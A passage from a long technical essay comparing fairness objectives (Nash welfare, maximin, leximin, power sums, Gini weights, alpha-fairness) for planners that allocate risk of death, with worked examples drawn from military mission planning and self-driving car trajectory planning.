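Recording the draw also keeps the planner from repeating it. Military planners replan as the situation changes. Suppose the toss sends company A forward and the planner then runs again. If it counts only chances from that moment on, it will compare company A's 20 percent risk with company B's 1 percent and rate another toss as fairer than going ahead. It could go on tossing indefinitely. Some economists regard this kind of inconsistency as a reason to judge only final outcomes. A less drastic remedy is for the planner to keep a record that company A had an equal chance of escaping and lost, and to count that chance when it replans.

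### Averaging first or scoring first

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) studies the same choice in programs that learn a policy by trial and error. Its version of the MDP gives each of several "users" a separate reward, and a welfare function combines the rewards into one score. The paper mainly uses Nash welfare, which for two users is the square root of the product of their rewards, so it is zero if either user gets nothing.

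In their example, one policy gives the first user a reward of 1 and the second 0 half the time, and the reverse the other half. Another policy always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. Under the first policy, each user's expected reward is 0.5, so the welfare of the expected rewards is 0.5, slightly higher than under the second. But every time the first policy runs, one of the users gets nothing, so its expected welfare is 0, much lower than the second policy's. Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair every time and evens out only on average.

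That reasoning doesn't transfer directly to deaths, because a death can't be divided the way a reward can. If a mission will certainly kill one of two scouts, every possible outcome is unequal and the planner can only equalise their chances. But groups such as companies and villages can share losses, as Plans 2 and 3 show. A designer could therefore reasonably ask for ex post fairness between groups and ex ante fairness among the people within each group.

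Ex post fairness is harder to compute than ex ante fairness. Efficient methods exist for finding the policy with the best Nash welfare of expected rewards, but Fan and colleagues proved that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, even when the environment involves no chance. This means that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best answer unless P = NP, which most computer scientists expect to be false. Their proof uses a planner that hands out indivisible items one at a time to individual users. Assigning dangerous missions to companies is a similar problem, though with burdens in place of goods.

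The best action may also depend on the past. Fan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that shops for a household whose members like different desserts. To be fair this week, it needs a record of who got their favourite last week. Likewise, a planner given only the companies' current positions can't take into account that company A took last week's losses. Their algorithm keeps a running total of each user's rewards, adds the future rewards expected after each possible action, and chooses the action whose totals give the highest welfare. In two simulated environments it clearly outperformed methods based on weighted sums. They also describe a delivery company whose engineers raise the reward for serving neglected areas, after which the program neglects other areas. Raising the civilian weight had a similar effect in the worked case.

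### Equal risks and the number of deaths

Equalising chances can also change how many people are likely to die at once. Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, proved this in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). He was thinking of projects such as power plants, which often put one small group at risk for the benefit of another, as he observed in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*.

Two people are enough to derive the result. In the first arrangement, one of them is certain to die and the other is safe. Their risks are (1, 0), and exactly one person dies. In the second, each has an independent risk of 0.5. Both survive with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, both die with probability ¼, and exactly one dies with the remaining probability of ½. Both arrangements have one expected death. Now suppose that the planner gives each outcome a value u(d) that depends only on the number of deaths, d.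 It prefers the equal risks if

¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

Subtracting ½u(1) from both sides and doubling gives

½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1)

The second line describes a preference for an even gamble between no deaths and two deaths over one certain death. A planner that prefers equal independent risks must therefore prefer to gamble on the number of deaths. Keeney defined catastrophe aversion as the opposite preference, for a likelier loss of a few people over a less likely loss of many when expected deaths are the same. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers one certain death to a half chance of two, which reverses the inequality, so no single u can satisfy both preferences.

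The result also holds when no one starts out facing certain death. If two people have independent risks p and q, with p the larger, both die with probability pq. Moving an amount δ of risk from the first person to the second changes this to (p − δ)(q + δ), an increase of δ(p − q − δ). This is positive as long as δ is less than p − q, and the chance that both survive rises by the same amount. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) prove the result for any number of people with independent risks, and for a broader definition of "more catastrophic" that includes any wider spread around the same expected number of deaths.

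A 1982 technical note, also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, reports a test in which people compared the certain loss of one person out of N with an independent risk of 1/N for everybody. A majority showed catastrophe aversion. But the person who would certainly die was "as yet unidentified", so respondents may have assumed that everyone had an equal chance of being that person. If so, both options were equally fair ex ante, and the answers don't show that people would give up equal chances to avoid a catastrophe. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) cites several later surveys in which the public did not support giving extra weight to large accidents, although some government agencies do so. A designer therefore can't settle the choice between equal chances and equal outcomes by appealing to what people want.

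### How the risks are linked

Keeney's conflict depends on the two people's risks being independent. A fair draw between them also gives each a 0.5 risk of death, but exactly one of them always dies.

| Arrangement | Individual risks | Nobody dies | Exactly one dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen victim | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent risks | 0.5 and 0.5 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Draw for one victim | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
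| Shared fate | 0.5 and 0.5 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

The draw equalises chances without making the number of deaths more variable. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, give the example of a hurricane that may destroy one of two cities but not both. A government can spend its whole emergency budget on one city or divide it between them. Dividing it gives every resident the same risk, and the chance of losing a city is the same either way. A military planner would be in the same position if an enemy reserve could reach either of two crossings but not both.

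Fairness ex post can also conflict with avoiding catastrophe. In the table, the shared fate is the only arrangement in which the two people always end up equal, and it also has the highest chance that both die. Gajdos and colleagues illustrate this with a sinking boat that has four passengers and a lifeboat for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, in which case exactly two people die, or put everyone in the lifeboat, which will then sink with probability one half. Each passenger's risk of death is 50 percent either way. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes will choose the draw, someone who wants people to share a common fate will choose the overcrowded lifeboat, and a planner that minimises expected deaths will be indifferent.

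*Evaluating Life or Death Prospects* (Bovens and Fleurbaey, 2012) compares many ex ante and ex post rules for cases in which each person either lives or dies. It starts with two people whose risks are independent, and finds more ways to satisfy both kinds of objective at once than when outcomes can take any value. This may be because, as the table shows, replacing (1, 0) with independent risks of 0.5 both equalises the two people's chances and halves the probability that one dies while the other lives. The draw also equalises their chances but leaves that probability at 1. A designer who wants both kinds of fairness therefore needs to know how the risks are linked.

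Bernard and colleagues work through a case between these extremes, in which two people face independent risks of death of ½ and ¼, so both die with probability ⅛. Moving ⅛ of risk from the first person to the second leaves each at ⅜. The chance that both die then depends on how the new risks are correlated. It rises to ⅜ if they are as closely linked as possible, stays at ⅛ with a slight negative correlation of −0.066, and falls to zero if one person's death always means the other survives. Equalising can therefore make a catastrophe more or less likely. But when the risk is transferred from someone who is certain to die, even the best arrangement, such as the draw, can only keep the spread from growing.

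They also give the example of a car navigation system that evens out accident risks between good and bad drivers but runs on software that could fail in every car on the same day. Sending every company along one well-defended road could have a similar effect.

In an operation of realistic size, these links matter much more than the effect Keeney identified. If the 300 people in Plan 2 have independent risks, the number of deaths has a standard deviation of about 5.2 and will usually lie between 20 and 40. The standard deviation would be only slightly lower, about 4.6, if the same 30 expected deaths all fell on company A. But if the members of each group in Plan 2 live or die together, with a separate 10 percent chance of death for each group, nobody dies 73 percent of the time and at least 100 people die the other 27 percent. If one strike would kill all three groups, 300 people die one time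 in ten. The worked table is the same for all three versions of Plan 2, because every individual risk is 10 percent.

Correlations between pairs of people aren't enough to tell such cases apart. Bernard and colleagues give an example with three people in which no two people's deaths are correlated, before or after a transfer of risk. The transfer raises the variance of the number of deaths from 5/8 to 6/8, yet lowers the chance that all three die from 1/8 to zero. The difference would show up in the lists of simulated deaths that an audit uses, provided designers don't reduce them to averages.

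### Who dies with whom

Designers who want several of these things at once can measure each one and add up the scores. Keeney and Robert Winkler took this approach in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), which separates the fairness of the process from the fairness of the eventual deaths and combines both with the loss of life in one utility model. Rakesh Sarin's *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, published the same year, offered measures of ex ante and ex post equity and a way to rank options by these measures together with the number of deaths. Designers using either method still have to decide how much each kind of fairness is worth in lives.

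In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984), Peter Fishburn took six principles of fairness for two people and worked out the largest sets of them that a single ranking could satisfy. Fishburn and Philip Straffin extended this approach to larger populations in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989) by comparing complete descriptions of who might die with whom. They also pointed out that people may care about how deaths are spread across groups such as families or neighbourhoods, and this concern would also apply to villages.

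A complete description of a plan's risks gives the probability of every possible set of deaths. For 300 people there are 2³⁰⁰ such sets, a number with 91 digits. Fishburn and Straffin identified the condition under which a planner can use only two lists, one of each person's risk of death and one of the probability of each number of deaths. For 300 people, 599 numbers are enough to work out both lists.

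Gajdos and colleagues object that the two lists omit how many others a person dies with. In their military example, soldiers can patrol a dangerous area separately or in groups, where they risk all dying together. They suggest that if death is easier to face in company, the group patrol may be better even when each soldier's risk and the chance of each number of deaths are the same either way.

The example is less convincing than it looks, because those conditions allow little difference between the options. With two soldiers at equal risk, the chance that exactly one dies determines each soldier's chance of dying alone. In practice, moving from separate patrols to a joint one changes how likely each number of deaths is. If each soldier has a 10 percent risk of dying, separate patrols with independent risks have an 18 percent chance of one death and a 1 percent chance of two, while a joint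 patrol whose members live or die together has a 10 percent chance of two deaths. The commander has to weigh companionship against the greater chance of losing both soldiers.

A clearer example is a factory where an accident could kill everyone on one of four shifts, with a probability of 1/8 for each shift. Under one rota, one of five workers is alone on two shifts and has a 1/4 chance of dying alone. Under another, two workers are each alone on one shift, so each has a 1/8 chance of dying alone. Each worker's overall risk is the same under both rotas, as are the chances of one death and of three. Gajdos and colleagues prefer the second rota because it spreads the risk of dying alone. To take this into account, a planner needs each person's chance of dying with each possible number of others. For 300 people, that is 89,701 numbers, which a computer can handle.

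### Priority for the worse off after the event

A designer might hope to protect people at high risk by giving more weight to whoever ends up worse off. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can apply this idea to final outcomes. They pass each person's final well-being through a function g that rises ever more slowly, add up the results, and take the expected value. If lives are otherwise alike, however, people can end up at only two levels, alive or dead. With N people and d deaths, the score of an outcome is

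(N − d) × g(alive) + d × g(dead) = N × g(alive) − d × [g(alive) − g(dead)]

The bracket is a fixed positive number, so maximising the expected score is the same as minimising expected deaths. Suppose being alive counts as 100, being dead as 0, and g is the square root. Each death then lowers the score by 10 points, whether the victim's risk beforehand was 20 percent or 1 percent. The four plans score 2,780, 2,700, 2,750 and 2,800, so the planner returns Plan 4, as it would without g. Adler and colleagues prove that, in general, the value of reducing someone's risk under this rule doesn't depend on how high the risk was. If some people's lives were worse in other ways, the rule could differ from a simple count of deaths, but it still wouldn't take account of how high each person's risk was.

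Designers can extend the rule by applying a second function to the total for each outcome before averaging. Adler and colleagues show that a function that rises more and more slowly produces catastrophe aversion, while one that rises faster and faster produces a preference for equal risks when the risks are independent. Designers therefore face Keeney's conflict again when they choose the function's shape.

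With such a function, the value of saving one person depends on what happens to the others. In an example from Adler and colleagues, a policy saves a man called Joe from a disaster that has a 25 percent chance of happening. They use a logarithm as the second function and count death as half the well-being of life. Saving Joe is worth about 0.072 if two other people die in the disaster and about 0.046 if they survive it. A planner with this objective would put more effort into saving the last survivor of a patrol than into saving one soldier from a patrol that was otherwise safe.

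Giving priority to the worse off does not reduce to counting deaths if being worse off means having a lower chance of survival before the event. Minimising the sum of squared risks gives priority in this way, which is why it selects Plan 3 over Plan 4 in the worked example.

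## Giving priority to the people at greatest risk

The sum of squared risks is one of many prioritarian objectives, which give more weight to reducing a person's risk the higher that risk already is. Designers can make the priority weaker or stronger than squaring does, as long as they apply it to people's risks before the event and not to final outcomes.

The strongest version is maximin, which counts only the people at the highest risk. The planner chooses the plan π with the lowest value of

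max over people i of rᵢ(π)

where rᵢ(π) is person i's risk of death under plan π. The name comes from problems about benefits, where the same rule maximises the smallest share. Researchers who use it usually cite the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that social inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. In the worked case, a maximin planner returns Plan 2.

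Maximin ignores everyone except the people at greatest risk, so it can allow avoidable deaths. Suppose the planner finds a Plan 5 with risks of 10, 3 and 2 percent. Nobody is worse off than under Plan 2, and expected deaths fall from 30 to 15, yet maximin rates the two plans equally. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) treat this as a violation of Pareto optimality, the basic requirement that a policy must score higher than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

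Leximin fixes the problem by breaking ties. It compares the plans' highest risks first, then their second highest if those are equal, and so on, so it selects Plan 5. But it helps only with exact ties. If company A's risk under Plan 5 were 10.1 percent, leximin would select Plan 2 instead, even though that would lower the highest risk by only a tenth of a percentage point and result in 14.9 more expected deaths.

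### Computing a maximin policy

Picking the smallest maximum from a list of four plans is trivial. It is harder when the planner has to choose actions step by step in an MDP. Zhang and Shah (2015), in *On Fairness in Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give each person or group a separate reward and turn the problem into a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves well. Its main variables are the probabilities xₜ(s, a) that at step t the operation is in state s and the planner takes action a. The programme is

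maximise z

subject to z ≤ Σ xₜ(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) for every person or group i

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions, and Rᵢ is the expected reward to i. Further constraints ensure that the probabilities fit together: the probability of being in a state must equal the total probability of arriving there from the step before. If a person's reward is −1 when they die and 0 otherwise, their value is minus their risk, and maximising z pushes down the highest risk. To recover a policy, the planner divides each xₜ(s, a) by the total for that state, which gives the probability of taking action a there.

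That probability can lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the best maximin policy may involve chance. For the four plans, the best policy uses Plan 3 with probability 14/23, about 61 percent, and Plan 4 otherwise. Company A and the village then each face a 9.3 percent risk, company B faces 4.4 percent, and the total is about 23 expected deaths. Compared with Plan 2, the highest risk any group faces is lower, and there are seven fewer expected deaths.

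The advantage exists only before the draw. Afterward, either company A faces a 14 percent risk or the village faces a 16 percent risk. Zhang and Shah warn that random policies can be undesirable or even unethical, for instance when they decide which patients get critical medical equipment. A designer who rejects such a draw has to restrict the planner to deterministic policies and accept the higher death toll of Plan 2.

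Zhang and Shah define four maximin criteria, which differ in when they take the minimum. The linear programme finds each group's expected total and then takes the lowest. A second, ex post criterion takes the lowest total in each possible run of events and averages those. Zhang and Shah found no efficient exact method for this criterion, although the solution to the linear programme gives upper and lower bounds. It is also nearly useless for individual lives. The lowest outcome in a run is survival only if everybody survives, so the planner would maximise the chance of no deaths. With 20 or more expected deaths and independent risks, that chance is practically zero under every plan. The criterion makes more sense for groups, where the lowest outcome is the losses in the worst-hit company.

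The two remaining criteria are "greedy", which means they assess fairness at every step. They are faster to compute, but they can fail to reward taking turns. Suppose one of two companies must patrol on each of two days, at a 4 percent risk per patrol. Each company faces a total risk of about 4 percent if they alternate, while one company faces about 8 percent if it goes twice. The linear programme therefore ranks alternating higher. Both greedy criteria penalise a schedule for the worst-off company's risk on each day, which is 4 percent whichever company goes, so they rate the two schedules equally.

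Linear programmes become slow as the number of states grows. In *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang and Shah had earlier developed a faster method that treats the problem as a game. The planner picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the group whose result will count. The opponent always tries to pick the worst-off group, so the planner's best strategy is a maximin policy. A large problem has too many policies to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and adds more only when one side can improve its result.

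In the worked case, the search might start with Plan 4 and the village. If the opponent always picks the village, the planner's best answer is Plan 1, which lowers the village's risk to 1 percent. The opponent then switches to company A, whose risk under Plan 1 is 20 percent. With both plans and both groups in the game, the best mixture of Plans 1 and 4 limits the highest risk to 9.6 percent, and the opponent's best strategy is to pick company A 45 percent of the time. Against that strategy, Plan 3 scores 9.1 percent, which is lower, so the algorithm adds it. The new best mixture is the lottery between Plans 3 and 4. Neither side can improve on this result, so the search stops. In a real problem, finding the planner's best answer means solving an ordinary MDP with a weighted total as its reward. Fast methods for this already exist.

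Zhang and Shah tested the game method on a factory that moves resources between work cells. With four cells and 12 units of resource, it took 11 seconds, compared with 68 for the linear programme. With six cells and 18 units, a problem with about 50 million combinations of state and action, it took 43 minutes. Where they could compare its approximate results with exact ones, the approximate results were less than 8 percent worse.

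They also added a small multiple of everyone's average result to the objective, which makes the solution Pareto optimal. In the example they report, maximising the total gave the four cells results between 117 and 444, while the fair policy gave each cell 251 and reduced the total by less than 4 percent. The loss was small because resources could move freely between cells. Planners can't always shift danger so easily, and in the worked case Plan 2 has 50 percent more expected deaths than Plan 4.

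### Maximin in a collision

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed maximin for self-driving cars that cannot avoid endangering someone. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives an example. Four pedestrians step into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrians, and each has a 5 percent chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1 percent chance. In either case, everyone else has a 99 percent chance.

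Leben's algorithm finds the worst survival chance under each action, 5 percent for braking and 1 percent for swerving, and selects the action for which it is higher, so the car brakes. If two actions tie, the algorithm compares their next worst chances, as leximin does, and if all the values tie, it selects an action at random.

Braking leads to 4 × 0.95 + 0.01 = 3.81 expected deaths, and swerving to 0.99 + 4 × 0.01 = 1.03. By braking, the algorithm accepts nearly three more expected deaths to raise the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points. If the pedestrians had the 1 percent chance of survival and the passenger the 5 percent chance, the car would swerve. Forecasts of crash survival are unlikely to be accurate enough to justify basing the decision on such a small difference.

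Leben replies that any moral rule gives counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that people would find this one more acceptable if they reasoned as Rawls recommended, without knowing who they would turn out to be. *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Keeling, 2017) argues that there is reason to reject this answer, and the numbers in this example support doing so. A person with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 76 percent risk of death if the car brakes and 21 percent if it swerves. They would choose braking only if they ignored those odds. Rawls did want people to ignore the odds when choosing the basic rules of a society, but a planner is built to calculate them.

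Another objection is that the algorithm leaves out information that some people think relevant, such as how many years of life each person has left. Leben answers that designers could add it, though a car would then need access to everybody's medical data, which would have obvious social drawbacks.

A third objection is that people might neglect precautions, because the algorithm protects whoever is most likely to die. Leben considers the effect small because such collisions are rare and precautions are useful the rest of the time. This reply is weaker for an army, which assigns dangerous tasks every day. If a planner spares whichever company has the highest forecast risk, commanders have a reason to exaggerate the danger to their companies.

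### Graded priority

Designers who find maximin too extreme can raise each risk to a power p and minimise the sum:

r₁ᵖ + r₂ᵖ + … + rₙᵖ

With p = 1 the sum is expected deaths, and with p = 2 it is the sum of the squared risks. As p grows, the largest risk dominates and the ranking approaches leximin. The priority given to a small reduction in a soldier's risk r is proportional to rᵖ⁻¹, so a soldier at 16 percent risk has 8 times the priority of a soldier at 2 percent when p = 2, and 64 times when p = 3. These ratios are probably the easiest way to explain p to a commander.

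Another family, the generalised Gini functions, comes from the economics of inequality. The planner sorts the risks from highest to lowest, multiplies them by weights that never increase down the list, and adds them up. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) lists the special cases: equal weights give the average, putting all the weight on the worst-off gives maximin, and weights that fall extremely steeply give leximin.

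| Objective (lower is better) | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Planner returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 20 | 10 | 14 | 16 | Plan 2 |
| Sum of powers, p = 1 | 22 | 30 | 25 | 20 | Plan 4 |
| Sum of powers, p = 2 | 402 | 300 | 257 | 264 | Plan 3 |
| Sum of powers, p = 3 | 8,002 | 3,000 | 3,085 | 4,112 | Plan 2 |
| Gini weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 10.5 | 10 | 9.8 | 9 | Plan 4 |
| Gini weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 14.3 | 10 | 11.5 | 11.8 | Plan 2 |

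The power p doesn't have to be a whole number. The planner returns Plan 4 for any p from 1 up to about 1.91, Plan 3 from there to about 2.88, and Plan 2 above that. A designer with no particular reason to prefer a p of 2 to 1.9 therefore has none to prefer Plan 3 to Plan 4, although the two plans divide the danger very differently.

No set of Gini weights selects Plan 3. Averaging the ranked risks of Plans 2 and 4 place by place gives 13, 6 and 6, compared with 14, 6 and 5 for Plan 3. Plan 3 therefore has one more point of risk at the top of the list, where the weight is largest, and one less at the bottom, where it is smallest. Its score can't be lower than the average of the other two plans' scores, so it never beats both. The planner returns Plan 4 if the weight for the worst-off group is below 4/7 and Plan 2 if it is above 4/7.

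In their experiments, Tu and colleagues use weights that halve at each rank. For three groups, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so Plans 2 and 4 both score exactly 10. A planner using this reasonable-looking default would score a plan with 20 expected deaths the same as one with 30.

Alpha-fairness is a third family, and it works on benefits instead of burdens. If vᵢ is person i's benefit, such as their chance of survival, the planner maximises

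Σ vᵢ¹⁻ᵅ / (1 − α)

or the sum of the logarithms of the vᵢ when α = 1, which is the same as maximising their product, the Nash welfare described earlier. As Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, point out, α = 0 gives the plain average and the limit as α grows is maximin.

A given value of α has quite a different effect from the same value of p in a sum of powers. Alpha-fairness depends on proportional differences, which are small here because survival chances in the four plans all lie between 80 and 99 percent. The planner returns Plan 4 for every α up to about 10, Plan 3 from there to about 17, and Plan 2 only above that. A designer who set α = 2, expecting an effect like that of p = 2, would get no protection for the village.

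This also weakens an attractive argument for Nash welfare. Mandal and Gan propose four requirements for a fair objective in an MDP and prove that only Nash welfare, or a measure that ranks policies the same way, meets them all. One requirement is that the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratios of people's values under them. That is plausible for income, but for survival it means that an improvement from 80 to 88 percent counts the same as one from 90 to 99 percent. The improvement for the person in more danger should count for more, but it counts only slightly more per percentage point.

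Using risks instead of survival chances in the product makes matters worse. A planner that minimised the product of the three risks would get 20 for Plan 1, 1,000 for Plan 2, 420 for Plan 3 and 64 for Plan 4, and would choose Plan 1, the most unequal of the four. An objective that spreads benefits can concentrate burdens when it is applied to them, so a designer who borrows a formula has to check whether it is meant for benefits or burdens.

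### The price of fairness

Any objective that departs from minimising deaths may lead to more deaths. In the worked case, distributing risk more fairly adds 10 expected deaths under maximin and 5 under the sum of squares.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, measure the price as a proportion: the total benefit lost by choosing the fair solution, divided by the largest total available. They then ask how bad the loss can get. Suppose n parties could each reach the same maximum benefit if the planner served that party alone, and the planner may mix options freely. The loss from maximin is then at most

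1 − 4n / (n + 1)²

which is 11 percent for two parties, 25 percent for three, and almost 99 percent for 300. For proportional fairness, which corresponds to α = 1, the limit is 1 − (2√n − 1)/n, or 9 percent for two parties, 18 percent for three and 89 percent for 300. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) adds exact limits for maximin when the parties' maximum benefits differ, and for proportional fairness with any number of parties.

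These guarantees are weak when the benefit is survival. Choosing Plan 2 over Plan 4 reduces expected survivors from 280 to 270. This 3.6 percent loss is far below the 25 percent limit for three groups, but it raises expected deaths by half, from 20 to 30. A 25 percent loss would mean 70 more deaths than under Plan 4, so a planner could stay within the guarantee and still more than quadruple expected deaths. The limit also becomes looser as designers divide people into more groups, which they have good reason to do.

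The actual number of extra deaths caused by choosing a fairer plan is more useful to know than the worst case. It depends on which alternatives the planner has found, and a lottery between plans can lower it considerably. The mixture of Plans 3 and 4, for example, adds about 3 deaths and has a lower maximum risk than Plan 2. A commander should therefore ask for a wider search before accepting a large number of extra deaths. A staff with only Plans 2 and 4 can't tell whether fairness requires the ten extra deaths or whether they result from not looking for something like Plan 5.

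### A fair risk planner for cars

The most complete planner of this kind is for self-driving cars. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built it at the Technical University of Munich, described it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), and published the code. At every time step, the program generates many possible paths for the next few moments from the car's current position, estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user, and selects one.

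The program defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gets the probability from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain those predictions are. The harm estimate comes from American crash records and depends on speed, mass, the angle of the collision and the point of impact. In a collision between a 1,500-kilogram car and a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the formula assigns about 94 percent of the change in speed to the cyclist because the car is so much heavier. The program deliberately ignores age, sex and other personal characteristics.

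The cost of a path combines four terms:

- The average-risk term is the mean of everyone's risk. The authors call it the Bayes principle, and minimising it alone would be the same as minimising the total.
- The equality term is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The maximin term is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power of at least 1.
- The responsibility term subtracts part of the risk to people who are themselves responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

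The maximin term considers only the severity of harm, whereas maximin applied to risk also considers its probability. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted a measure that would not let a low probability hide a severe injury. In the worked case, the term would not affect the choice of plan, because the greatest harm anyone could suffer is death under all four plans, whether the chance is 1 percent or 20 percent. A military planner needs to apply maximin to risk, or at least to ignore harms below some probability.

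The equality term has a more serious fault. By itself, it rates a plan under which everyone has a 50 percent risk as highly as Plan 2, since neither has any differences. It can even reward the planner for making someone worse off with no gain to anybody. Adding the average-risk term doesn't necessarily prevent this. With equal weights on the two terms and three groups, their sum works out as

highest risk + ⅓ × middle risk − ⅓ × lowest risk

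so the score improves when the safest group's risk rises. Plan 3, with risks of 14, 6 and 5 percent, scores 14.3. If the village's risk rose from 5 to 6 percent, one more villager would be expected to die, neither company would be any safer, and the score would improve to 14.

The same calculation works for any number of people, n. Raising the lowest risk by one point adds 1/n to the average and takes 2/n off the equality term. If the equality weight is more than half the average-risk weight, the planner can therefore improve its score by raising one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their simulations, so their equality weight was above that limit. Their results don't show the car endangering anyone for the sake of equality, but these two terms don't rule it out. The generalised Gini function avoids this fault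 as long as its weights are all positive, and so does a sum of powers.

The Munich planner assigns responsibility to road users for three reasons. They are responsible if a collision could happen only because they broke the rules. Motorists carry a small share for driving something heavy and fast, and road users who had more room to avoid the collision, such as the driver behind in a rear-end crash, are more responsible. The planner limits each person's responsibility to less than 1 so that nobody's risk drops out of the count. This works only if the responsibility term is an average, like the average-risk term, but the paper prints it as a sum. With a sum and five road users, a person with a responsibility of 0.5 would have a net weight of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the planner would count danger to them as a benefit. An army that copied this term would also have to decide whether villagers who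 stayed after a warning were responsible for their own risk, which Margalit and Walzer gave good reasons to deny.

Besides these four terms, the planner has a maximum acceptable risk. It sorts paths into four levels of validity and chooses from the highest level that contains any path, so it takes a path that exceeds the maximum only if no better one exists. For instance, if overtaking slow cyclists would carry too much risk and staying behind them wouldn't, the car stays behind. If no path is fully valid, the planner drops comfort and travel time from its objective and minimises only the risk cost.

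These fallback levels suit a car on the road, which always has to do something next, but a commander can usually postpone or cancel an attack. If every plan exceeds the acceptable risk, a military planner that fell back to the next level would return the least bad attack, when the right response might be to tell the commander that no plan is acceptable.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded from real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they compared the 100 highest for each type of road user. Taking risk into account made everyone safer. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner moved risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, and it reduced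 their risk by more than it raised the car's. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

The simulated accidents broadly matched the risk estimates, but pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm under the ethical and selfish planners. The authors attribute this discrepancy to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

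Several parts of the design remain untested. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the authors left the responsibility term out of the evaluation. They used example weights and left society to decide the real ones and the maximum acceptable risk. The comparison also lacked a planner that minimised average risk for all road users without fairness terms. The selfish planner gives other people no weight, so any planner that counts them should shift some risk to the car. The simulations therefore show that counting everyone helps pedestrians, but not what the equality and maximin terms add.

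*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) comes close to supplying the missing comparison. Its planner minimises an average of the risk to the car and the risk to other road users, with no term for equality or the worst-off. In 683 scenarios, it put 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk on the car than a planner that considered only the car's risk, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. A simple average thus produced the same kind of shift as in Munich. A planner that considered only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger without making others consistently safer.

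Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticise the Munich planner for estimating every risk from the car's point of view. A driver with a car in their blind spot has less information about what that car will do than the car has about the driver, so the same manoeuvre can be riskier for one than for the other. They also cite a published comment that some of the Munich principles can directly oppose each other. Among the four plans, for example, the average-risk term favours Plan 4 and the equality term favours Plan 2. Such conflicts are to be expected when an objective has several terms, and they are why the weights matter so much.

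Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, applied the Munich definition of risk to a program that learns to drive by trial and error in recorded traffic that includes pedestrians and cyclists. The program maximises ordinary driving performance while keeping ethical risk below a set limit. Dangerous moments are rare in such data, so the program replays them more often during training. It reduced ethical risk compared with the baseline methods while maintaining driving performance. But a limit on total risk doesn't control how that risk is divided, so a learned policy could meet it by concentrating risk on a few people.

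### How far exact methods scale

A planner can score thousands of finished plans by any of these formulas almost instantly. Planning step by step is much harder, because each added unit multiplies the number of joint states. The Swedish program described earlier places up to 16 platoons. If each could be at one of four strength levels, there would be 4¹⁶ joint states, or about 4.3 billion, before counting positions or the enemy.

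Tu and colleagues studied this problem in 2024 using weakly coupled MDPs, in which each unit has its own small MDP and the units affect each other only by competing for limited resources. Their test case was a set of ageing machines that share a replacement budget. They wrote an exact linear programme for the generalised Gini function, but it needs at least one constraint for every joint state. With three states per machine, five machines have 243 joint states and 100 machines have about 5 × 10⁴⁷. They report optimal scores only for up to five machines.

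If the units are identical, the planner needs to record only how many are in each state. That leaves 5,151 combinations for 100 machines and 969 for the 16 platoons. Identical units also make the fairness problem much simpler. Tu and colleagues proved that a policy that maximises the ordinary total and treats the units as interchangeable is optimal for every set of Gini weights. This is because averaging over all the ways of assigning units to roles gives each unit the same expected result without changing the total.

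The theorem would apply to companies A and B if they had the same training, equipment and starting position. The planner could then minimise their total deaths and assign the roles at random, and a fairness term would bring no further benefit. The theorem doesn't extend to the village, because villagers can't take a company's place in the assault. It also covers only expected results, so the company that draws the worse role still takes the losses.

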